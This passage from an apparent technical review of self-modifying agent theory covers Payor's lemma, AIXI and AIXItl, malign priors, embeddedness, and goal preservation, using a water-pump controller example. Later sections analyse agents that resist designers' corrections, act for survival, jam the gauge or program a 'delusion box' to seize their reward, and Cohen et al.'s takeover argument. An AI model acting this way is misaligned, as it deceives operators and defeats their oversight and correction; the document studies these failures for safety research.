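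An average that shrinks to zero still allows infinitely many errors. If the agent wrongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it does so only 20 times in the first million rounds, but it never stops. This may be acceptable when the agent can undo every rewrite. If one rewrite could remove a safeguard permanently, the average is a poor measure of the risk, and an agent that has to explore may try that rewrite deliberately.

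### Payor's lemma

Recent work also looks for a replacement for Löb's theorem that copes better with uncertainty. The main candidate is a lemma named after James Payor, which Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses to prove that a group will cooperate. It states:

If T ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then T ⊢ *x*.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, lets *x* mean "everyone in the group cooperates". The inner statement □*x* → *x* then means that the group is trustworthy, because if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma requires that verified trustworthiness be enough to make the group cooperate, and concludes that the group cooperates. The proof is short:

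1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well. T proves this, so it also proves □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
2. Together with the lemma's assumption, this gives □*x* → *x*.
3. T has now proved □*x* → *x*, so it also proves □(□*x* → *x*).
4. The assumption then gives *x*.

The proof needs neither the self-referential sentence L nor the general principle that T can prove what it proves. Critch estimates that it makes the proof of cooperation about a third as long as one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

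The greater attraction is that the lemma may still hold when □ means "has a probability of at least 0.95". Löb's proof combines uncertain beliefs, which lowers confidence. If an agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to both "A implies B" and A, it can be sure only that B has a probability of at least 0.90. In step 1 of Payor's proof, the implication is a theorem, so no confidence is lost. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* makes essentially this observation, but cautions that its axioms for probability may not be right.

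Demski (2025, *Comparing Payor & Löb*) explains why Löb's theorem shouldn't carry over to probabilities. An agent can be confident that its estimate of a flood is accurate without expecting a flood, whereas Löb's theorem would make trusting a belief enough to hold it. He also finds cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile, since it can fail when two agents use slightly different theories, even if both are confident in both theories. He would like to turn Payor's lemma into a general decision procedure, but doesn't yet know how for agents that reason with probabilities.

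## AIXItl and other agents assembled from arbitrary programs

The agents described so far contain one proposer, which the designer has to choose. AIXItl, a design by Marcus Hutter, starts with every program up to a certain length. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward the program will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could overestimate its reward, so AIXItl uses only programs with a formal proof that they never do.

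### AIXI and the universal prior

AIXItl is a computable relative of AIXI, which Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI considers every computable model of the world at once, whereas the pump's agent had only one. That model left out the pressure in the inlet pipe, so the agent loaded Surge, the program that split the pipe.

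Each model is an environment program, which reads the agent's actions and returns percepts, including a reward. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), and AIXI drops it as soon as its output conflicts with what the agent has observed. Ray Solomonoff invented this weighting, called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior, for predicting sequences. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

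Suppose only two environment programs still fit the pump's history: a 10-bit program in which the pipe withstands any pressure, and a 12-bit program in which it splits under Surge. (Real descriptions of a pump would be far longer.) Their weights have a ratio of 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Surge scores 0.60 if the pipe holds and 0.05 if it splits, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49. The installed program scores 0.50, so AIXI keeps it.

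No computer can run AIXI. An algorithm can make successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, but nobody can tell when they have settled.

### How AIXItl chooses an action

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) first considers limiting the length and running time of the environment programs. The resulting agent would still have to search through all sequences of actions. In chess, it would be sure to beat only very poor players, those that use brute force with far less computing time. Hutter therefore limits the length and running time of the programs that choose actions instead. He compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually types Shakespeare. The difficulty is recognizing which program has produced the best action.

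In each cycle *k*, a candidate program p outputs an action and a rating w_k. Let V_k(p) be the expected future reward, under the universal prior, if p chooses every action from cycle *k* onwards. Hutter calls p a valid approximation, written VA(p), if

w_k ≤ V_k(p) for every cycle *k* and every possible history.

A valid program may underrate itself but never overrates itself. The designer sets a maximum program length *l*, a maximum number of steps per cycle *t*, and a maximum proof length l_P. AIXItl then works as follows:

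1. It generates every string of length l_P and keeps those that are proofs of VA(p) for some program p.
2. It discards any of these programs that is longer than *l*.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the full history for at most *t* steps. A program that doesn't finish gets a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest rating.
5. It receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

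AIXItl performs the first two steps only once, because a proof of VA(p) covers every later cycle. By contrast, Fallenstein and Soares's agent checks a new proof for every proposal.

Suppose three programs compete to control the pump. The table rescales their ratings so that a full tank counts as 1. (Hutter leaves the weights unscaled, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

| Program | Rating | Proof of VA(p) | Value under the universal prior |
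|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.3 | yes | 0.80 |
| Accurate | 0.7 | yes | 0.70 |
| Boastful | 0.9 | none | 0.20 |

AIXItl has discarded Boastful, so it compares Modest's rating of 0.3 with Accurate's 0.7 and takes Accurate's action. Without the proof requirement, Boastful would have won with a plan worth only 0.20. Modest has the best plan, but AIXItl doesn't choose it because Modest's rating is too low. AIXItl would still have discarded Boastful's plan if it had really been worth 0.95.

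Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl can miss a program that produces good actions quickly but needs an unreasonably long time to justify a high rating. He also acknowledges that it can miss a program p for which VA(p) is true but unprovable, or provable only by a proof longer than l_P.

Some valid programs are easy to find, however. Because rewards are never negative here, a candidate that adds up the contributions of only some environment programs cannot overestimate the total. Hutter shows that programs of this kind, given enough time, come as close as we like to AIXI's expected reward.

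He also suggests that a program could try to prove in each cycle that its current rating is not too high, and output a rating of 0 whenever it finds no proof. He expects VA(p) to be easy to prove for such a program. This seems too optimistic if the program uses the same theory as AIXItl, because a general proof of VA(p) would then run into the Löbian obstacle. Programs that directly calculate a lower bound avoid this problem.

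### What the optimality theorem says

Hutter's theorem states that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program p that is at most *l* bits long, takes at most *t* steps per cycle and has a proof of VA(p) no longer than l_P. This means that in every cycle, after every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as p's. The set-up takes O(l_P² · 2^(l_P)) steps and each cycle takes O(2^*l* · *t*). AIXItl's own code has length O(log(*l* · *t* · l_P)).

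These computing times rule out all but toy versions. With *l* = 40 bits, *t* = 1,000 steps and l_P = 200 bits, a processor that runs a billion steps per second would take about 13 days per cycle and about 2 × 10⁴⁸ years for the set-up, ignoring constant factors. Hutter expects the set-up to take most of the time, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

The theorem compares ratings and not rewards, which seems to be a more important limitation for safety. Suppose the pump will run for two more days. A program called Drain plans to empty the tank on Monday for cleaning, earning 0, and to fill it completely on Tuesday, earning 1. A program called Steady earns 0.4 a day.

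| Day | Drain's rating | Steady's rating | AIXItl follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | 0.8 | Drain | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.3 | 0.4 | Steady | 0.4 |

Neither program overrates itself on either day, and AIXItl's rating is the highest on both. But AIXItl earns 0.4 in total, whereas Steady alone would have earned 0.8 and Drain alone 1. Drain's rating on Monday was based on Drain staying in control on Tuesday, but it lost control because it underrated itself that day. Hutter recognizes this danger and compares it to continuing another player's game of chess. He expects few problems when the task divides into separate episodes, such as individual games. For other tasks, the theorem does not guarantee that AIXItl earns as much as any one of its candidates would have earned alone.

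Hutter says that if a computable solution to AI problems exists, AIXItl is one. This appears to also require that the solution assumed to exist can prove high ratings for itself and that other programs don't interrupt its plans.

VA(p) also doesn't restrict how a program earns its reward. Suppose an operator pays the pump's agent according to the gauge, and one candidate program would jam the gauge at "full". If the universal prior gives this a high probability of working, the candidate can have a valid proof and a rating of 0.95, and AIXItl will follow it. The proof prevents the program from overstating its expected reward, but the program can still deceive the operator. Hutter writes that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He thinks AIXI would probably not tamper directly with its reward signal, because tampering is unlikely to help it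 survive. This offers little reassurance, since an agent could tamper with the signal and protect itself as well.

### Judging programs by their record

An agent could avoid losing good programs that lack proofs by judging each program on its results. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) that does this. In each round the agent chooses one of finitely many options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent also states its own estimate of the reward. The definition has two requirements:

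- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of delivered minus promised rewards over these tests, must fall without limit.

The agent can therefore go on rejecting an attractive promise only if the hypothesis keeps failing to deliver.

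Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

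Suppose Boastful starts with a wealth of 2, promises 0.9 and delivers 0.2. It wins the first two rounds, losing 0.7 each time, which leaves it with 0.6. Accurate, which promises and delivers 0.7, then wins the third round. If Boastful's allowance in round *n* is 1/*n*, it can win again whenever it has saved slightly more than 0.7. Each of these wins costs it about 0.5, so it wins only about 28 times in the first million rounds. If Boastful delivered 0.95 instead, it would gain wealth with every win and stay in control without having to prove anything.

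The method also needs much less computation than AIXItl. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. It needs the extra time because a BRIA that covers all hypotheses within a limit cannot generally run within that limit.

Learning from rewards also helps with self-reference. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5, or a second option that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5 in almost every round, without ever having to work out what an untaken option would have given.

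If one option always gives a reward of at least 0.5 and the agent can easily identify it, the agent's average reward is at least 0.5 in the limit. This resembles the guarantee that the pump's agent does no worse than its fallback, but it covers only the long-run average, so the agent can do badly on any number of mornings at the start.

Testing is also dangerous, because the agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. A BRIA follows Boastful repeatedly, whereas AIXItl never does. If Boastful's program could wreck the pump, a single test might do so. The installed program would then no longer earn 0.5, so the condition for the guarantee would fail. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately define their agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so their theorems do not address such damage.

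### Strategic hypotheses

The environment programs in AIXI's mixture are untrusted as well, since the mixture includes all of them. They only make predictions, but Christiano argued in 2016 that some might make them in order to influence whoever relies on them. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, wrote up the argument at greater length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws for a very long time.
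2. Intelligent beings may evolve there and take control of much of that universe.
3. They may want to influence other universes, and realize that someone there might use the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. They could then produce data that match this user's observations until an important decision, and false predictions after that.

A program could predict the user's observations by simulating another universe whose inhabitants choose the predictions strategically. AIXI would weigh this program against one that describes the user's world directly. The direct program has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the observations are made. The simulation only has to specify its own universe and how to read data from it, because the inhabitants work out the rest. Each bit saved doubles a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits shorter starts with about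 1,000 times the weight. Both programs predict the same observations up to the decision, so AIXI would have no evidence against the simulation before then.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions how the simulated beings could exploit the universal prior if no computable universe could contain anyone able to calculate it. According to a reply to that post, understanding a prior well enough to influence it may take far less computation than using it. This seems right, because the beings only need to know which programs are likely to have a high weight.

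*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises a harder problem, which is that the beings cannot see which parts of their universe the program copies to its output. In one example, a machine has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, which gives 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possible output rules. Nothing the beings observe favours any one of these rules over the others.

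Christiano replies in the discussion that almost none of these rules would read data from the user's camera either. The beings could place the same message in many conspicuous places, such as the highest-energy events in their universe or patterns of matter the size of stars. He expects many more rules to read one of these messages than to read an ordinary camera. The disagreement depends on the sizes of these two tiny fractions of rules, which neither side calculates.

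In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before but still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". For the prior to be malign, the simulated universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for many simulations, and its inhabitants would have to care about other universes. Strategic hypotheses also lose weight over time, because one that predicts interference at a particular decision is ruled out if no interference occurs. Wyeth expects the agent to learn eventually that nobody is interfering, though this might take many years.

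Choosing a different prior may not solve the problem. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that a more general argument gives the same result without relying on the universal prior.

AIXItl has the same problem in principle, because *l* and *t* limit the programs that choose actions, while V_k(p) still averages over all environment programs. A proof that a rating is valid does not protect the agent if strategic hypotheses have distorted that average. In practice, a candidate with little time might leave out any environment program that simulates a whole civilization, but it would have to leave out detailed simulations of the real world for the same reason.

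### An agent outside its environment

According to Wyeth, AIXI is open to strategic hypotheses because the universal prior doesn't represent the predictor as running on a computer inside the world. This also prevents AIXI from reasoning properly about self-modification.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI is like someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. It responds to what it observes, but it calculates as if nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy.

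Suppose the pump's controller can free some memory by deleting the file that contains its own program. This raises today's score from 0.75 to 0.80, but tomorrow there will be no program to run and the tank will stay empty. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action tomorrow whatever happens today. If it has no other reason to expect trouble, it expects 1.50 from keeping the file and 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55 from deleting it, although deleting it actually yields 0.80.

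AIXI can represent some consequences of such a change. Its mixture includes environment programs in which the pump ignores all commands once the file is gone. But these programs describe a change in the world, with AIXI still issuing commands that have no effect. Until someone deletes the file, these programs fit the history no better than programs in which the file doesn't matter, and afterwards AIXI is no longer there to learn. Hutter describes a similar case, a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out, and concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive.

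AIXI also can't represent a successor that is a copy of itself, because its environment programs are computable and AIXI isn't. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside the class that AIXI considers. Theorems that assume the true environment belongs to this class don't apply to such an environment.

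An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict both its own actions and its percepts with one universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. A hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as the world. Suppose one hypothesis always predicts the percepts with certainty but gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5, while another gives probability 0.9 to both the observed percept and the action taken. After ten cycles, the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first has grown by a factor of about 124 (0.81¹⁰ / 0.5¹⁰), although it is worse at predicting the world. A longer program that combines the strengths of both would eventually overtake it.

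Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns even an extremely simple environment, where the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. This sequence is a worst case, and joint AIXI might never choose it. The agent's probabilities may also add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is not yet known whether a similar result holds for environments with chance events.

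Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI, an earlier design, more promising. It gives both the agent and the environment programs access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what such programs will do. The agent then belongs to the same class as its environments, so the mixture can include other agents like it. An algorithm can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely. However, reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly improves itself. For example, a faster proposer would not help an agent that can already calculate everything instantly.

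AIXItl is computable, so the universal prior includes worlds that contain a computer running AIXItl. But each candidate program's rating assumes that the program will choose every future action, while AIXItl selects a program again in each cycle. The rating reflects the effect of an action that would delete AIXItl's own program only if the environment programs used to calculate it stop responding to the candidate's actions. AIXItl's procedure also has no step for changing itself, so it can switch between candidates but never approves a successor.

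## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

AIXItl never rewrites itself, but a Gödel machine can rewrite almost everything, including its utility function. Schmidhuber argues that the machine can't install a "bogus" utility function that would lead it to expect big rewards without justification, because it must first prove that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function.

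Suppose the pump's controller has a utility function equal to the fraction of the tank that is full in the evening, and could replace it with one that always returns 1, the maximum score. The controller evaluates this change by how full it expects the tank to be, and a successor that values all water levels equally has no reason to run the pump.

This argument seems right if the machine's theory is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine keeps its goal. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one, and sometimes the best way to achieve a goal is to give it up. Suppose the controller fills the tank to 75 per cent each day. A neighbour credibly offers to fill it completely every day if the controller adopts a utility function that counts only the electricity it saves. Under the present function, the offer is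 worth 1 a day instead of 0.75, so the controller accepts, and from then on the water level doesn't count towards its utility.

### The offer to become a simpleton

In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring study agents that resemble AIXI but can rewrite their own code. The environment can read this code but not change it. In the "Simpleton Gambit", the environment offers an agent the highest possible reward if it turns itself into a simpleton that can only repeat one default action.

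Orseau and Ring find that agents seeking reward, a fixed goal or new knowledge all accept the offer, since the environment can give each of them what it seeks. They leave open whether an agent that seeks to predict its observations would accept. An agent that wants only to preserve its own code refuses, because accepting would destroy that code.

If the offer is real, accepting it is correct by the agent's own utility function. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* adds that an agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer ends up with very little, because it can no longer act. Suppose the pump's controller earns 0.75 a day now and, as a simpleton, would earn 1 a day if the offer is real and nothing if it is false. It accepts whenever it is more than 75 per cent sure that the offer is real.

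In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) also let the environment overwrite the agent's code. Under reasonable assumptions, the reward-seeking agent then behaves like one whose only goal is survival, presumably because it can't collect rewards once the environment has overwritten its code.

### An agent that its world computes

A year later, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* made the agent a full part of its world in two steps. First, the agent's program proposes its next version, but the environment determines the actual one. The environment may install the proposal unchanged, damage it, or replace it with an update from human engineers. Second, the environment runs the program, so the agent has no more computing power than its world provides.

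If π₁, π₂ and so on are the successive states of the agent, the value of its history before time *t* is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum runs over everything the environment might turn the agent into next, and ρ gives the probability of each. The function u scores the history, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*. The formula has no separate actions or observations. The designer chooses only the initial program, up to a maximum length, and the environment determines what the agent becomes after that.

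Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial program has to avoid them. But the utility function need not appear anywhere in that program. It isn't clear what keeping its goal would mean for such an agent, other than continuing to protect the heart.

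The model also rules out one optimality guarantee, that an agent will do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For every agent, there is an environment that checks the agent's code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

According to Orseau and Ring, a Gödel machine can't predict or control changes that its environment makes to its code or its computer. They allow one exception, in which outsiders submit new code with a proof that the machine can check. Schmidhuber is more optimistic about hardware, suggesting that a machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 of them building itself a faster computer. The disagreement seems to depend on the axioms, since the machine could prove this only if they described its hardware as something its actions can change. Fallenstein and Soares use a model similar to Orseau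 and Ring's for their proof-based agents and ask whether those agents tile.

### Three ways to evaluate a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues ask which agents would make harmful changes if they could change anything about themselves at any time. The answer depends on how the agent calculates the value of an action that includes a rewrite. Let u be its present utility function and π its present policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones that the action installs. Let *h* be the history after the action and the next percept. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less the agent values each later step. The three value functions are:

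- **Hedonistic:** E[u′(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)]. The agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then.
- **Ignorant:** E[u(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)]. It uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- **Realistic:** E[u(*h*) + γV(*h*, π′)]. It uses its present utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

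Suppose the controller has two days left and can install the utility function that always returns 1. It runs Careful today in either case, which fills the tank to 75 per cent. If it keeps its utility function, it will run Careful tomorrow as well. If it changes the function, its successor will leave the pump off, since all water levels will then be equally good. Ignoring discounting, the three calculations are:

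| Value function | Keep the utility function | Install "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 | 1 + 1 = 2 | install |
| Ignorant | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 | either |
| Realistic | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | keep |

Only the realistic agent's estimates match the amount of water that will actually be in the tank. Everitt and colleagues prove that for a hedonistic agent, installing the utility function "always 1" is optimal in every situation. An ignorant agent may change its policy in any way or leave it alone, because it rates all these options equally. It wouldn't try to damage itself, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. The Mars rover that breaks its computer on a rock could be an ignorant agent.

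For realistic agents, the theorem states that if the initial policy is optimal, every later policy the agent installs also chooses optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. In outline, the proof is:

1. Suppose the agent installs a successor that would act worse than the present policy after some possible percept.
2. The agent could have taken the same outward action and kept its present policy, which acts optimally after every percept.
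3. The agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, so keeping the policy would have had a strictly higher expected utility.
4. An optimal agent would therefore not have installed that successor. The same argument applies to the successor's own choice, and so on.

The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that does the same thing faster. The successor may also contain bad instructions for histories that will never occur, since those instructions don't affect what it does.

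The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the percepts depend on the rewrites themselves. This excludes cases where the environment rewards a particular rewrite, such as the neighbour's offer and the Simpleton Gambit. The agent must also know which actions would modify it. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption too strong and would prefer an agent that learns the consequences of self-modification. A realistic agent may still tamper with its reward, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts that function evaluates.

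### Small errors in choosing

The theorem also requires a perfect optimizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption and find that tiny errors can eventually ruin the agent. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice has expected utility within ε of the best available.

Discounting causes the problem. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ when measured from step 1. An ε-optimizer may accept any discounted loss up to ε, so the actual loss at step *t* can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1). This limit grows with *t* until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could earn from then on.

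Suppose γ is 0.9 per day, ε is 0.01, and the best program would fill the tank every day. The most the controller can earn is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. On the first day it considers a program that works perfectly until day 67 and then leaves the pump off forever. Measured from day 1, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, slightly less than 0.01, so the controller may install the program even though the loss measured from day 67 is the full 10.

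This limit also holds only on average over the percepts the agent might receive. A program that fails completely after an observation that has a probability of 0.001 would be acceptable, even if that observation came on the first day.

Tětek and colleagues compare this with agents that optimize perfectly but have an inaccurate utility function or belief. One agent's utility function is off by up to ε at each step. Another agent's belief assigns any set of percepts a probability that is off by up to ε.

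| Defect | Largest loss at step *t* | Loss for ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 on day 1, about 0.2 on day 30, 10 from day 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 on any day |
| Wrong belief | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 on any day |

The last two losses don't grow with time, because these agents never install a successor that is worse by their own mistaken standards. The loss of an agent that discounts the future too heavily doesn't grow either, but it can be large from the start. Suppose the agent must choose between a full tank for seven days with nothing afterwards, and nothing for seven days with a full tank forever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. If the right factor is 0.99, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2, and the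 agent loses about 86 out of a possible 100.

The contrast between choosing badly and knowing too little depends partly on how Tětek and colleagues set up the comparison. A fixed program could also contain an instruction to switch the pump off on day 67, but they appear to rule this out by treating the agent that can't modify itself as an ε-optimizer in every situation it reaches, including day 67. The self-modifying agent needs to be an ε-optimizer only at the start, because it may then replace the procedure that made its choices good.

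Tětek and colleagues' results are worst cases, so such an agent may deteriorate less than this. If the designer cares about day 67 as little as the discount factor implies, the agent has lost at most 0.01. The deterioration is a problem if the designer wants water every day and added discounting only to make planning manageable. Telling the agent about its own errors may not help, since its reasoning about them would contain errors of the same size.

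### Freezing the parts that evaluate the goal

A designer could try to prevent this drift by making part of the agent unchangeable, as in Goertzel's GOLEM, a design intended to combine goal preservation with radical self-improvement. A searcher proposes new programs for running the agent, a predictor estimates the futures each program would lead to, and a goal evaluator scores those futures. The agent can improve the searcher and predictor, but it cannot change the goal evaluator or the part that tests predictors against the record of past events. Goertzel argues, but does not prove, that such an agent will either continue to pursue its original goals or stop acting.

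Freezing these parts should help with the program that fails on day 67, because that program would no longer choose its own replacement. On day 67 the goal evaluator would give a low score to leaving the pump off, and the agent could install a better program. The agent would still have to notice the failure in time, and freezing doesn't help with damage that nobody can undo.

Goertzel's argument holds only if the frozen parts stay in control. The program that runs the agent must be unable to overwrite them, feed them false records or act without their approval, and this depends on the hardware. In Orseau and Ring's embedded model, a designer can't simply declare that a part will never change, because the environment computes every part of the agent.

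The argument also depends on an accurate predictor. If the predictor leaves out the pressure in the inlet pipe, the goal evaluator will approve Surge, the program that splits the pipe, even though the goal is unchanged. A better predictor can cause a different problem if it describes the world in new terms. A goal evaluator that reads a variable called "water level" may have nothing to score in a model that describes only molecules. Someone then has to translate between the two descriptions, and a mistake in the translation changes the goal in practice even if its code stays the same.

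### Keeping a goal that causes harm

An agent that keeps its goal also keeps any mistakes its designer made in specifying it. For example, a realistic pump controller prefers Bold, which scores 0.9, to Careful, which scores 0.75, although Bold sometimes floods the workshop. After the first flood, the designer may want to add a penalty that would make the agent choose Careful. This correction would lower the agent's score under its present utility function by 0.15 a day, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that realistic agents will resist such corrections, and write that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

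Goal preservation can interfere with an agent's learning what its designers want. If each lesson replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to stop the lessons, because it judges the next function by its present one. A designer could instead use a single utility function that refers to what people want and treats the lessons as evidence about it. The agent would then have a reason to keep learning, if the designer had correctly described how lessons count as evidence.

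Exploration has a similar weakness. A designer may program an agent to try unfamiliar actions occasionally so that it can discover errors in its model of the world. If these trials lower expected utility under its current model, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop making them. For the pump, this could prevent a dangerous test of Surge, but also harmless experiments that would have shown how the pipe responds to pressure.

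## Why a proof of optimality is not a proof of safety

An agent can keep its goal, pursue it optimally and still cause harm, even if all its proofs are correct. There are at least four separate reasons. First, the formal score may be a signal that the agent can take control of. Second, a good average score does not rule out a catastrophe. Third, a guarantee about long-run performance still allows disasters along the way. Fourth, what counts as optimal may depend on the beliefs the agent starts with.

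### Seizing the reward signal

Ring and Orseau study this problem with a "delusion box", a device that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. At first the box changes nothing, but each of the agent's actions includes a program for the box to run, so the agent can alter what it observes. For the pump's controller, the box could be a circuit on the wire from the water gauge that can replace any reading with "full".

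Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of learning agent, all with unlimited computing power and a box that lets them program their own observations. The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report the maximum reward. The agent with a fixed goal judges success by its observations, so it makes the box display success whenever that is quicker than achieving the goal. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box constantly, because it learns little about the world from observations it has programmed itself.

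The reward-seeking agent can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let *r* be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × *r* + (1 − P), which assumes the agent earns the maximum reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For a controller that earns 0.75 a day, this threshold is 0.8.

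If the utility function is the reward signal, a verifier doesn't stop the agent from tampering with that signal. A change that does so can come with a valid proof, as with the AIXItl candidate that would jam the gauge. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the delusion box.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent is likely to discover such a shortcut if it has to learn its goal from rewards. Suppose a computer reads the gauge every evening and sends the controller a number between 0 and 1. Two hypotheses fit everything the controller has seen: the reward depends on the water in the tank, or it depends on the number the controller receives. The controller can test them by making the gauge read "full" when the tank is half empty. It then receives a 1, which supports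 the second hypothesis. No observation can refute that hypothesis, because the controller learns its reward only from the number. The controller therefore has a reason to take control of the number and to stop anyone from repairing the gauge.

The argument makes six assumptions, which are roughly these:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
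3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker ones, including humans, at any game it is possible to win.

In an article for The Decoder, they conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

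Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail. A chess program that has only ever observed chessboards probably does have a strong bias towards the hypothesis that winning brings reward, because the alternative hypothesis has to include a whole world containing a computer that records the results. An agent whose goal covers only the next few minutes may never gain enough from an experiment to justify running it.

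Other critics object that training an agent with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want them. A monk may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Quintin Pope, one of these critics, thinks an agent might still seize control of its reward, but to protect its current goals. Cohen replies that an agent that does well at unfamiliar tasks, such as a series of new video games, has to work out where its reward comes from.

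The objection about training has some force for neural networks, whose goals nobody writes down. But it doesn't apply to AIXI, or to a Gödel machine whose utility is the sum of its rewards, because these agents maximize reward by definition. The inference from tampering to human extinction seems weaker, since it holds only if the agent is far more powerful than the people who would try to stop it.

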